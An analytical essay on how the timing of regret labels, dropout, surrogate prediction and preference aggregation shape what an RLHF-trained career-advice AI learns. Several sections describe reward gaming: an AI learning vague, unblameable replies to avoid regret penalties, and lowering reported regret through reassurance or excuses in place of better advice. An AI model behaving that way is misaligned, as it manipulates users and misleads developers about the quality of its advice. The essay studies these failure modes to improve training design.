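### Regrets that never reach the developer

The threshold formula assumes that the developer records both kinds of regret equally well. A developer who asks only people who acted in effect sets I to zero, which makes the threshold A/A, or 1. The AI would then advise change only when success was certain. Waiting ten years to ask would not help, because the data would still not include regret over missed opportunities.

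Partial recording has a milder version of the same effect. If a fraction q of the regret over missed opportunities reaches the developer, the threshold becomes

$$\frac{A(t)}{A(t) + q\,I(t)}$$

With the invented ten-year figures and q = 0.25, the threshold is 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67, the same as the one-week labels gave when the developer recorded everything. Failing to record three-quarters of the regret over missed opportunities would therefore cancel the whole effect of waiting ten years. This could happen in practice, because the simulated outcomes in RLHS and the email prompts in BITE both capture actions better than missed opportunities.

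People who stayed can also report regret over a job that would have failed. Gilovich and Medvec argue that people idealise lost chances, so some will wrongly believe that the job would have gone well. Let f be the probability that someone who turned down a job that would have failed reports the full regret I. The expected regret from advice to stay then rises to [p + (1 − p)f]I. With f = 0.25, the ten-year threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.20, and the AI would recommend moves that fail almost four times in five. A developer could check for this mistaken regret by finding out what happened to the company that a user turned down, and to the people it hired instead.

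### Decisions that break the pattern

The model predicts that asking people long after a decision will make an AI bolder only if regret over actions is relatively strong at first and relatively weak later, which isn't true of every decision.

After a bad experience, people may expect inaction to cause more regret than action from the start. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002) asked 165 Dutch students about two football coaches. One coach brings in three new players, the other leaves his team unchanged, and both teams lose 3–0. When students knew nothing about earlier matches, 75% expected the coach who made changes to feel more regret. This rose to 91% when both teams had won their previous match 4–0. But when both had lost it 4–0, 67% expected the coach who changed nothing to feel more regret.

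In a second experiment, 75 students rated each coach's regret from 1 to 7. When the scenario included an earlier defeat, they gave the coach who acted 2.9 and the coach who did not act 4.8. When it included no earlier result, the ratings were 4.9 and 4.0. If these ratings stand for A and I, the threshold is 0.38 after a defeat and 0.55 without an earlier result. Because the stakes are the same for both coaches, this comparison is cleaner than one between people's worst regrets. However, the ratios are only approximate because the scale starts at 1.

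The earlier defeat mattered only if it revealed something about the team's quality. In a third experiment, both coaches managed amateur teams. When the teams had lost to other amateurs, 76% of students expected the coach who then changed nothing to feel more regret. When the teams had lost to much stronger professionals, a defeat that revealed little, only 54% did.

A user whose employer has twice promoted someone else ahead of her is in a similar position to a coach after an informative defeat. If she stays and things get worse, she may regret staying within weeks. Labels collected soon after the decision would already favour advice to leave, so collecting them later would do less to make the AI bolder. The experiments show only what students expect fictional coaches to feel, but they give a developer reason to include what happened before the decision in the data. Otherwise the reward model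 would learn an average threshold that suits neither users with a history like hers nor users without one.

The pattern can reverse when an opportunity won't come again. In *Now or Never*, Abendroth and Diehl (2006) studied purchases that people could make only once, in a field study and two laboratory experiments. People saw not buying as a loss and at first regretted it more than buying. Regret over not buying then declined, while regret over buying grew only if the product turned out to be of little long-term use.

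In the model, this could mean that A starts at 2 and I at 4, which gives a threshold of 0.33. If I later falls to 2, the threshold rises to 0.50, and if a disappointing purchase also raises A to 3, it rises to 0.60. In this case, the longer horizon makes the AI more cautious. A job offer that expires on Friday resembles these purchases, but a job can affect someone's income and friendships for decades, so regret over refusing one may not fade as quickly as regret over leaving something in a shop.

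Irreversible actions are another exception. If action regrets fade partly because people repair their mistakes, as Gilovich and Medvec argue, regret over an action that nobody can undo should fade less. Suppose regret over a failed irreversible action is still 6 after ten years, while regret over a missed opportunity has risen to 4, as in the earlier example. The threshold is then 0.60 instead of 0.33. Regret over the action could conceivably rise to 8, since much of the regret in the sterilisation cohort seems to have appeared late, and the threshold would then be back at 0.67.

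An AI trained on ten-year labels should therefore become only slightly bolder, if at all, about irreversible decisions. But it might become bolder than it should if most decisions in the data are job moves and purchases that people could reverse. A reward model may then learn that failed actions cause little lasting regret and apply this to an operation or the sale of a family home. Recording at the outset how hard each decision is to reverse would help the reward model tell these cases apart.

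### Duty and pleasure

Asking about regret later could also change an AI's advice in ways that measures of caution and boldness would miss. Keinan and Kivetz, in *Repenting Hyperopia*, found that people regret having chosen duty over pleasure more as time passes. They use "hyperopia", the medical term for long-sightedness, to mean excessive self-control.

In one of their studies, 63 people in airports and a city park recalled a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure. The researchers randomly assigned each person to recall a choice from either the previous week or at least five years earlier, and one in which they had chosen either work or pleasure. Participants then rated their current feelings from 1 to 7.

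| Current feeling | Choice made last week | Choice made at least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Regret over choosing work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Missing out after choosing work | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Regret over choosing pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Guilt after choosing pleasure | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Keinan and Kivetz attribute the pattern to the fading of guilt. Someone who goes to a party when she has work to do may feel guilty the next day, but the guilt seldom lasts for years. If she skips one party to work, she loses little, but after years of such choices she may notice how much she has missed.

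This differs from the shift between action and inaction, because going to a party and staying at a desk are both actions. Another of their studies compared two kinds of inaction. Students thinking about the previous week's winter break mostly regretted not studying, working or saving more. Students thinking about the previous year's break mostly regretted not travelling, spending or enjoying themselves more, and this pattern was even stronger among alumni looking back 40 years.

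The two shifts can work together or against each other when a user is deciding about a job. If she is thinking of leaving a dull, secure post for a year of travel, both would make ten-year labels more favourable to going. If she has a pleasant job and an offer of a prestigious but exhausting one, the shift towards regretting inaction favours accepting the offer, while the shift towards regretting duty favours refusing it. A developer who measured only how often the AI advised change might see no difference overall, even though the AI had started to recommend pleasure over duty in both situations.

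The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. The study of work and pleasure had only about 16 people in each group, and people recalled different decisions from the two periods. A choice to work that someone still remembers after five years probably involved missing something memorable, such as a wedding, whereas a choice from last week may have involved missing a film. People forget most ordinary evenings at their desks, so they can't report regretting them five years later.

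Keinan and Kivetz also limit their claim to dilemmas in which both options have real value. They expect regret to last after lapses that people recognise as mistakes, such as compulsive shopping or years of smoking. Chun, Park and Thomas (2019) go further and argue that people regret unhealthy consumption less immediately afterwards than long afterwards, because they at first react defensively to the unpleasant feeling of having broken their own goals. Their experiments included restaurant customers and smokers. For advice about such habits, asking about regret later would favour restraint.

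Just thinking about what they might regret at a distant date can change what people choose. Keinan and Kivetz entered 122 students in a real lottery and let them choose the prize, either a $30 voucher for a chemist's or a year's subscription to a nightlife magazine. Of those who first considered which choice they would regret more in ten years, 68% chose the magazine, compared with 34% of those who considered the next day and 40% of those who were not asked about regret. An AI that had learned to ask "How will you feel about this in ten years?" could therefore influence a decision without recommending anything.

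### Advice that nobody can blame

The threshold model gives the AI only two possible replies, "go" and "stay", but an AI could also tell the user that both options have merits and that the answer depends on her priorities. She would then have no advice to regret following when the developer later asks. Using the one-week figures and an even chance of success, expected regret is 3 for "go", 1.5 for "stay" and almost zero for the vague reply. An AI penalised only for regret could learn to be vague however long the developer waits to ask, even when it knows something that should settle the matter.

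Asking about the decision instead of the advice removes much of this incentive, as long as the developer contacts everyone who asked for help. If half the users who get the vague reply go and half stay, their average regret is 2.25, and "stay" becomes the better reply. The developer could also reward advice that helped people, so that avoiding regret isn't the only way to earn a high score.

Some ways of reducing regret would still work after this change, because regret depends on how responsible people feel. Zeelenberg and colleagues asked students how responsible each coach was for his team's defeat. The result of the previous match strongly predicted which coach they expected to feel more regret, but it no longer did after the analysis accounted for responsibility. The students rated regret and responsibility in the same session, so this does not prove that responsibility caused the difference.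 If it did, an AI could lower reported regret by making people feel less responsible for their choices. It could assure a user that anyone in her position would do the same, or give her a convincing excuse in advance. She might then report little regret even though the AI had not improved her decision.

Asking later may weaken this effect if people forget the excuse, or strengthen it if the excuse becomes part of how they explain the decision. Either way, a developer would need evidence about outcomes, such as pay, health or whether the user later reversed the decision, to tell whether people report little regret because the advice was good or because they had a good excuse.

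### Do language models already favour inaction?

An AI's response to regret labels also depends on the tendencies it had before training on them. Psychologists call the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting "omission bias". In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) first compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with 285 Americans on 22 moral dilemmas. The models usually endorsed inaction and showed a stronger omission bias than the people did. A second study with 490 people found the same bias. It also found that the models, except GPT-4o, tended to answer "no" even when rewording made "no" stand for the opposite choice.

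*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one example, a driver has hit a deer, which lies in pain on the road. In the first version, a friend will put it down if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver stops him. A model that favors killing the deer will tell the driver to ask in the first version and not to intervene in the second. A model that answers "no" in both versions chooses inaction, although the deer suffers in one case and dies quickly in the other.

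The models gave this double "no" in between 6% and 55% of the dilemmas. Larger models in each family did so less often, with the rate falling from 49% to 11% for Llama, from 55% to 30% for Gemma and from 27% to 17% for Qwen. Gemini-2.0-flash had the lowest rate, but it also answered "yes" to both versions in 23% of cases, so it chose to intervene whatever the result.

These rates probably overstate how often models favour inaction in general. Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which an AI gave conflicting answers when playing five different moral philosophers. The average rate on these dilemmas was about 30%, compared with about 17% on a random selection from the full set. Choosing inaction in their test also always means answering "no", so the test cannot distinguish a preference for inaction from the tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and colleagues found.

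The form of the question also matters in other ways. Lee and colleagues found that models chose inaction less often when they reasoned step by step or stated a moral principle before answering, and more often when they first gave a tentative answer and then argued against it. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. An AI giving career advice usually explains its reasoning and isn't limited to yes or no, so its bias could be weaker than in these tests, or absent.

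The eight models were also mostly small or old, and moral dilemmas differ from job offers. In Anthropic's example of sycophancy, the AI encourages someone to quit without a plan, which is the opposite of favouring inaction. The evidence therefore supports checking each AI for bias in either direction before training it on regret labels, rather than assuming that every AI starts out cautious.

A starting bias can persist because developers usually penalise a model during RLHF for moving too far from its original behaviour. With the standard form of this penalty, the ideal balance between a high score and staying close to the starting model is

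$$\ln\frac{\pi(\text{go})}{\pi(\text{stay})} = \ln\frac{\pi_0(\text{go})}{\pi_0(\text{stay})} + \frac{r(\text{go}) - r(\text{stay})}{\beta}$$

Here π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives each piece of advice, π is the probability after training, r is the score from the reward model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose each score is the negative of the expected regret, and β is 1. For a user with an even chance of success, going scores 1 point higher than staying with the ten-year labels, and staying scores 1.5 points higher than going with the one-week labels.

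| Starting model advises going | After training on one-week labels | After training on ten-year labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 18% | 73% |
| 30% of the time | 9% | 54% |

A developer who trained the more cautious model on ten-year labels would end up with an AI that advised going about half the time. The labels favoured going, but the starting model's caution would have cancelled most of their effect. The developer could easily conclude, wrongly, that people's regrets after ten years were evenly balanced between going and staying.

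## What is lost by waiting years for an answer?

The ten-year labels in these calculations came from every user and depended only on how the decision had turned out. A developer who waited ten years would hear from only some users, and their answers would also reflect everything else that had happened to them since. The delay also does harm. Suppose 100,000 people a year ask whether to accept a job offer, and a flaw in the AI's advice leads an extra 2% of them into decisions they come to regret. If the developer relies on five-year labels alone, 10,000 people will have made such a decision before the developer can learn of the flaw from the first answers.

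### Who still replies

Suppose a developer writes to 1,000 users five years after the AI advised them, and 200 of them (20%) regret their decision. If 16% of those 200 reply and 6% of the other 800 do, the developer gets 32 replies from people who regret their decision and 48 from people who don't. The regret rate among the 80 replies is 40%, twice the true rate. Without any assumption about the 920 people who didn't reply, the developer knows only that the true rate is between 3.2% and 95.2%.

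Losing respondents can also bias the results the other way, making regret look less common than it is. In Levitt's coin-toss experiment, people whose change had gone well seemed especially willing to answer. Users who have given up on the AI may be the hardest to reach. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 specialists from online platforms and universities, who warned that even short experiments include too many highly active users and may miss inactive ones entirely.

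The usual correction weights each reply by the inverse of that person's probability of replying. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 users still use the AI and 500 have stopped. Current users reply 20% of the time, and 10% of them feel regret. Former users reply 4% of the time, and 30% of them feel regret. The developer receives 100 replies from current users, 10 of them regretful, and 20 from former users, 6 of them regretful, so the raw rate is 13%. Counting each current user's reply 5 times and each former user's reply 25 times gives 50 + 150 = 200 regretful users out of 1,000, the correct 20%.

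This works because regretful people in each group are as likely to reply as everyone else in it. In the first example, regret itself made people more likely to reply. Weighting replies by 1/0.16 for people with regret and 1/0.06 for people without it would correct the estimate, but the developer would need to know who felt regret before hearing from them. The developer can see only the overall reply rate of 8%, so every reply counts 12.5 times and the estimate stays at 40%. Even valid weights make the result less stable. If three more of the 20 former users in the second example happened to report regret, the estimate would rise from 20% to 27.5%.

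A better remedy is to pick 100 of the 920 silent users at random and try much harder to reach them, for example by phoning them and offering payment. About 18 of them would report regret. Scaling that up to all 920 and adding the 32 who replied at once brings the estimate back to roughly 20%. But this works only if nearly all of the 100 answer, which is far easier to achieve after three weeks than after ten years.

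Dropout doesn't always change what an AI learns. Suppose 16% of people with regrets reply and 6% of people without them do, whichever choice they made. The odds of regret among the replies are then 16/6 times the true odds for both moving and staying. A reward model that scores advice by the log of those odds would shift both scores equally, leaving the difference between them unchanged. But what the AI learns can change if the reply rates depend on the choice. Suppose 20% of people who moved and 25% of people who stayed feel regret, but only 8% of regretful stayers reply, perhaps because they don't think staying is worth reporting. If the other reply rates are the same as before, 40% of the movers who reply and 31% of the stayers who reply will report regret. The AI would learn to advise staying, although a larger share of stayers regretted their choice.

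### How much of the regret belongs to the advice

Suppose the user takes the new job on the AI's advice. In the second year a competitor buys the company, in the fourth she has a child, and in the sixth she moves to another city for her partner's work. When the developer asks after ten years whether she regrets taking the job, her answer reflects all of this. She may also have consulted the AI about each later step, in which case her regret could stem from any of several conversations.

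Later events make the effect of one piece of advice harder to detect, even if they are pure chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups whose scores have a standard deviation of σ, a researcher needs roughly this many people in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Suppose that after a year, two kinds of advice differ by 8 points on the 100-point Decision Regret Scale, with a standard deviation of 20. By the formula, a study would need 100 people per group. If after ten years the difference has shrunk to 2 points and the standard deviation has grown to 25, it would need 2,500. If 8% of people reply, the developer would have had to enrol over 31,000 in each group.

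If people are randomly assigned which advice they get, illness and redundancy should be equally common in both groups, except where the advice itself made redundancy more likely, and those extra redundancies count as part of its effect. Suppose that after ten years 180 of 1,000 people advised to go and 140 of 1,000 advised to stay feel regret. Leaving sampling error aside, advising people to go rather than stay raised the rate of regret by 4 percentage points. A developer can learn from this how good the advice was on average, but not whose regret it caused. The advice to go could have caused as few as 40 of the 180 cases, if the other 140 people would have felt regret whatever the AI had advised, or all 180, if it also spared 140 others from regret.

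Researchers have run such experiments with AI, though over weeks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. People in the AI groups discussed personal problems in 12 sessions over three weeks, often something unwise they had done or were considering, and the researchers recorded what participants did in response to the advice. The comparison between the three AIs is the most reliable, because the group without an AI only filled in surveys at the start and end. Any difference from that group could come from spending 12 sessions thinking about one's problems.

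Keeping a group away from AI for years would be harder still. The experiment in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) recruited people willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week and used a browser extension to block 36 web addresses. Its last survey came two weeks after the main one. Over ten years, people in a control group would ask another AI. The advice being studied would also change, because developers update their systems. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem with long experiments, which often end up measuring a series of changes instead of the original one.

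A developer also can't ethically randomise its advice on whether someone should resign unless both answers look about equally good. Levitt randomised in this situation, with people who could not decide. Such users are also the ones whose advice would change with the follow-up date, because their chances of success lie close to the threshold.

### Answers about a model that no longer exists

Llama 2, one of the models that Liang and colleagues trained, came out in 2023, and Llama 3 followed in 2024. Someone who took career advice from Llama 2 in 2023 could be asked whether they regret their decision five years later, in 2028, or ten years later, in 2033. Large developers now release new models several times a year, so by then the answers would be about a system many generations old.

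Advertising companies face this problem over days or weeks. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, describe a system at the video platform Kwai that predicts whether someone who clicks on an advertisement will later buy. Purchases can come long enough after the click that users and campaigns have changed in the meantime, so "fresh supervision is incomplete, while complete supervision is stale." Career advice faces the same problem over decades. Even a perfect record of who regretted changing jobs ten years ago reflects the employers, wages and house prices of that time.

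Regret labels collected years later can still help train newer models, because a reward model scores advice in a given situation regardless of which system wrote it. If a user with two children and six months of savings regretted following advice to join a start-up, that record can help train any later AI that advises a similar user.

For this to work, the developer has to store much more than the regret score:

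| What to record | Why a later developer needs it |
|---|---|
| The user's full request and circumstances | To find similar users |
| The exact advice, and how likely the AI was to give each alternative | To estimate how a different AI would have done |
| What would have continued if the user had done nothing | To tell action from inaction |
| Which parts of the advice the user followed, and when | To separate bad advice from ignored advice |
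| Her reasons at the time, and how reversible the decision was | To limit reconstruction from memory |
| Later outcomes, such as pay, health or a second move | To separate bad luck from a bad decision |
| The wording and date of every question, including unanswered ones | To correct for dropout |

The probabilities in the second row are easy to overlook. Suppose the old AI advised people in a given situation to go 80% of the time, and 30% of those it advised to go later felt regret, compared with 10% of those it advised to stay. The overall regret rate is 26%. If the old AI varied its advice at random among similar users, we can estimate that a new AI that advised going only 40% of the time would have produced a rate of 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%. If the old AI always advised going, the records contain no outcomes for people advised to stay. We also can't learn from the records how people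 would have fared with advice that no old model gave, such as a plan for negotiating a trial period.

Users have to provide part of the record soon after the decision. In interviews after the BITE study, Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that people's second judgments depended on whether they could reconstruct what they had asked, which parts of the answer they had used and what happened next. One participant had used an AI's travel itinerary to choose sights and hotels but had changed the schedule, a detail that few people would remember after ten years. Records of what participants had read online since the conversation helped them retrace their reasoning. The study's tool kept those records on the participant's own computer and asked permission to share only those from between the conversation and the follow-up. Keeping intimate details about thousands of people for ten years would require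 at least as much care, and people who object would be missing from the data.

### Predicting the late answer

Instead of waiting, a developer could measure something early that predicts late regret. Statisticians call this a surrogate. Doctors use tumour size this way when measuring survival would take too long. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several early measurements into one prediction.

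The method needs two groups of people. In the first, chance decides what advice each person gets, and the developer records early measurements S, such as pay, hours and regret after a year, along with background facts X. In the second, the developer knows S, X and also the late regret Y. The people in this second group need never have spoken to an AI. They could be members of a long-running survey who changed jobs ten years ago. From them the developer learns the surrogate index, which is the average late regret of people with given early measurements:

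$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\, X=x\,]$$

The developer then computes this prediction for everyone in the first group and compares the average for people advised to go with the average for people advised to stay.

The result equals the true effect on late regret under three assumptions. The advice must be random, or as good as random once X is known. The early measurements must predict late regret in the same way in both groups. The central assumption, called surrogacy, is that given the early measurements, the advice has no further effect on the late outcome:

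$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

Here W is the advice. In words, if two similar people give the same early answers, knowing which of them the AI told to go must not help predict who will feel more regret in ten years.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s that assigned welfare recipients at random. They knew how many participants in Riverside had jobs in each quarter of the following nine years, but treated those figures as unknown. They built the index from data on 13,725 people in three other places and tried to predict the programme's effect in Riverside.

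| How the effect was estimated | Effect on employment over nine years (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Actual result after nine years | 6.4 |
| Effect in the first six quarters, assumed to last | 11.7 |
| Surrogate index, first quarter only | 1.1 |
| Surrogate index, first six quarters | 6.1 |
| Surrogate index, first twelve quarters | 6.5 |

With a year and a half of data, the index estimated the programme's effect almost correctly, seven and a half years early. It allowed for the effect fading, whereas assuming that the early effect would last gave nearly double the true figure.

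Late regret would be harder to predict than employment was in Riverside. The outcome there was average employment over all nine years, which includes the first six quarters. Those quarters contribute 11.7 × 6/36, or about 2 points of the 6.4-point effect, so the early data already included almost a third of it. Early data would include no part of regret measured in the tenth year. The method also relied heavily on its assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data were compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

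### When the same early answer means two different things

Surrogacy fails if regret over actions fades while regret over inactions grows, and a developer would be waiting to find out whether that happens. Suppose an AI advises 100 randomly chosen people to move and another 100 to stay, and everyone follows the advice. After a year, each person rates their regret as 4 or 2. Over the next nine years, regret halves among people who moved and grows by half among people who stayed. The developer builds an index from earlier data that show the same pattern, with equal numbers of movers and stayers, using regret after one year as the only surrogate.

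| | People who moved | People who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Regret of 4 after one year | 60 | 40 |
| Regret of 2 after one year | 40 | 60 |
| Average after one year | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| True average after ten years | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Average after ten years predicted by the index | 3.0 | 2.8 |

People who stayed end up with far more late regret than people who moved, but the index predicts slightly more for those who moved. An early 4 becomes a 2 after ten years for people who moved and a 6 for people who stayed. The index predicts a 3.6 for both because it averages over everyone who gave the same early answer. An AI trained on these predictions would be as cautious as one trained on the early answers.

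The predictions in this example would be exactly right if the early measurements included whether the person moved. But nobody assigned the earlier movers and stayers at random. If people who cope well with setbacks are more likely to move, their regret may fade because of their temperament, and the index would wrongly attribute the change to the move. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden common causes of the early and late outcomes can lead to the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves the early measurement but worsens the late one. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for such hidden causes. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora in which estimates from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong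 sign.

The relationship can also differ between groups of people. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DMRL*, used the first day's data to predict the week-long results of changes to an advertising system. They found that the link between first-day data and week-long results varied so much between groups of users that a single predictor would mostly fit the largest group. A regret index trained mainly on young professionals might therefore mislead a developer about people close to retirement.

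Training on a surrogate can make it a worse predictor of the later outcome. One workshop participant described a company that finds that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and then sends a notification every 7 days. Early activity rises, but it no longer predicts later activity as it did before. Similarly, an AI trained to lower one-year regret could learn to reassure people. The index was based on people whom nobody had tried to reassure, so it might no longer predict later regret.

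Early results on online platforms are still usually a good guide. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions mostly involved quality. When Facebook switched off some of its filters against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing fell by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's level.

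Advice about jobs is probably closer to these exceptions than to a typical Netflix test, because there are specific reasons to expect regret over moving to develop differently from regret over staying. The workshop concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, though even a few such experiments can show whether a surrogate works. A developer would therefore have to follow some users for the full ten years to learn whether it could stop following the others earlier.

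### Learning while labels are still arriving

Advertisers have tested another approach on a large scale. They use incomplete labels straight away and correct for the part that has yet to arrive. Li and colleagues start from a simple identity. Applied to regret, it reads

$$p_1 = p_{10} \times F(1)$$

where p₁ is the share of people who have reported regret within one year, p₁₀ is the share who will do so within ten, and F(1) is the fraction of those ten-year regrets that appear in the first year. Suppose 5% of movers and 5% of stayers report regret in the first year. If half of all regret over moving appears that early but only a fifth of the regret over staying, the ten-year figures are 10% and 25%. The first-year labels alone cannot distinguish advice that people rarely regret from advice that they regret slowly.

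Li and colleagues learn how long purchases take to follow a click from the ones that arrive late, after correcting for how many people clicked at each date. In a live test at Kwai, their full method raised purchases and other desired actions by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9%. The same correction would matter for a growing AI service. Suppose 100 people asked for advice two years ago, 200 last year and 400 this year, and 5% of each group come to regret their decision in each of the first three years. This year's reports would include 20 from the newest group, 10 from the middle one and 5 from the oldest. A developer who counted them without correcting for group size would conclude that 57% of the regret over three years appears in the first year, when only a third does.

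A returned purchase is closer to regret. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied refunds on the Chinese shopping app Taobao. It compared a model that predicted lasting purchases directly with one that first predicted the purchase and then the refund. The two ranked products almost equally well, but the direct model predicted about 24% too many lasting purchases and the two-step model only about 4% too many. According to the paper, the direct model could not distinguish people who never bought from people who bought and returned the product. A developer working with regret labels should likewise predict separately whether people follow the advice and whether those who do later regret it.

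The system records a purchase as kept if it hasn't been refunded yet, so it doesn't have to wait for every refund. If a refund arrives later, the system adds a corrected record. It weights the records to offset the purchases that were wrongly recorded as kept at first.

These methods work because many customers complete the whole cycle within days. Luo and colleagues' analysis allowed three days for a purchase and six for a purchase and refund together. A developer studying how regret develops over ten years would complete one cycle per decade. Regret can also fade and return, whereas a purchase or refund usually happens once. These methods would therefore predict only a cumulative figure, like those from the sterilisation cohort.

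Optimising the early measurement directly is also risky. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index computed after only one month closely matched the effect on revenue over 18 months, but a targeting policy trained directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably outperform the company's existing policy.

### Simulating how someone will feel

RLHS avoids the wait by simulating what happens after the advice. A simulator can plausibly predict that a company with little cash may fail, or that a long commute will leave less time at home. To produce a regret label for ten years after the decision, it must also predict how the person will feel about those events by then.

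In Liang and colleagues' formal model, the user's state of mind can change after the conversation, but the preferences that determine what each outcome is worth to her stay fixed. That assumption is reasonable for a shopper who needs an 8K television. But they did not design their method for longer-term changes, so the model leaves out the person who wanted status at 30 and time with her family at 40, as well as the slow changes in guilt, fear and self-blame that may make later regret differ from early regret.

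Asking real people to judge a simulated outcome would not show how they would feel after living with it for years. Someone who reads today that she turned down a job and that the company then flourished can say how she feels now, but she has not spent ten years wondering about it. A language model playing her part would probably draw on what people commonly write about regret, including the belief that they mostly regret what they never did. Yeung found this pattern in people's predictions about others but not in their own worst regrets. A simulator could therefore reproduce the popular belief and make the AI's advice bolder than people's actual regrets would justify.

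Simulating late regret also weakens the method's main protection, which is that the AI cannot improve its score by talking. Late regret may depend on the conversation, for example if the AI gave the user an excuse to feel less responsible. A simulator has to include the conversation to capture this effect, but that gives the AI a reason to learn which excuses lower the predicted regret.

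## Should answers from several dates be combined?

A developer who waits for late answers, or predicts them from surrogates, will usually still have many more early ones. The simplest way to use both is to pool them. Suppose 30% of the answers collected on the day of the decision favour acting, for example by taking a new job, and 65% of those collected ten years later do. If 90% of the pool is early, 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 65% = 33.5% of it favours acting. If early and late answers are equally numerous, 47.5% does. In both cases, a reward model trained on the pool learns to favour staying in the current job. It would learn to favour acting only if late answers had more than 57% of the weight.

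When answers from several dates are pooled, the weight each date gets will mostly depend on how many people reply. If 72% of users rate the advice on the day and 8% reply ten years later, nine in ten answers are early. First-day views then count nine times as much as views from a decade later, without anyone having to choose that weighting. For the late answers to make up 57% of the pool, 96% of users would have to reply after ten years. A better reminder email could therefore change what the AI advises.

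Pooling answers from several dates would do little harm if every answer were a noisy measure of one stable preference. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, list among the premises of standard welfare economics that a single, coherent and stable set of preferences governs each person's judgments. They also describe a more radical view, that people have no ready-made preferences and form a judgment only when they have to choose or answer a question. If that is right, more answers make the average more precise, but it may not match what anyone wants at any time.

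### What a reward model learns when the date is missing

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's comparisons but isn't an input to the reward model. One of their examples is the date of a comparison, by which they mean the day of the week or the month, not the delay since a decision. They prove that a model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula combines hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it.

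The proof is short. Let p(a, b) be the share of answers that prefer reply a to reply b. Training raises a reply's score r(a) as long as the reply wins more often in the data than the scores predict, and lowers it in the opposite case. It therefore stops when, for every reply,

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The right-hand side is the reply's average Borda points per answer. If we add ½ to both sides, for the reply's comparison with itself, the left-hand side becomes the same increasing function of r(a) for every reply, so a reply with more points must have a higher score. This result assumes that data are plentiful, all pairs are compared equally often and each reply has its own score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work predates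 Bradley and Terry's.

With two possible replies, Borda count is a majority vote of the pool, but with three the result can be more surprising. Suppose the AI can give the user one of three replies: hold (stay in her job), trial (try the new company on a six-month leave of absence), or leap (resign and join). Early answers rank these hold, trial, leap, and late answers rank them leap, trial, hold. If 60% of answers are early, hold gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, trial gets 1.0 and leap gets 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so hold wins.

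Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count tends to favour replies that most people find acceptable over replies that divide them. That doesn't help the trial here, because it scores exactly 1.0 whatever the mix of dates. "Hold" scores twice the early share and "leap" twice the late share, so one of those two wins unless the pool is split exactly in half. According to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), RLHF without a penalty for departing from the starting model always chooses the reply with the highest Borda score, so every user in this position would hear "hold", although 40% of the answers ranked it last.

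The outcome can also depend on how many versions of a reply the developer includes. Language models can easily paraphrase the same advice. Suppose the developer adds two slightly worse-worded versions of "leap" to the comparisons, and everyone ranks them directly below the original.

| Reply | Points with three replies | Points with five replies |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Trial | 1.0 | 2.2 |
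| Leap | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Leap, second version | – | 1.8 |
| Leap, third version | – | 0.8 |

Leap now wins, although nobody has changed their mind and 60% of answers still prefer hold to every other reply. Borda count can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the method's known weaknesses. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many near-duplicates. Its guarantee assumes people are nearly indifferent between similar replies, so it would not cover this example, where everyone prefers the original.

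Some developers reduce the answers for each pair to a single majority label before training. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many others they beat in majority votes. Under that rule, Hold would win with or without the extra versions, but the late answers would have no influence, whether they were 40% of the pool or 4%.

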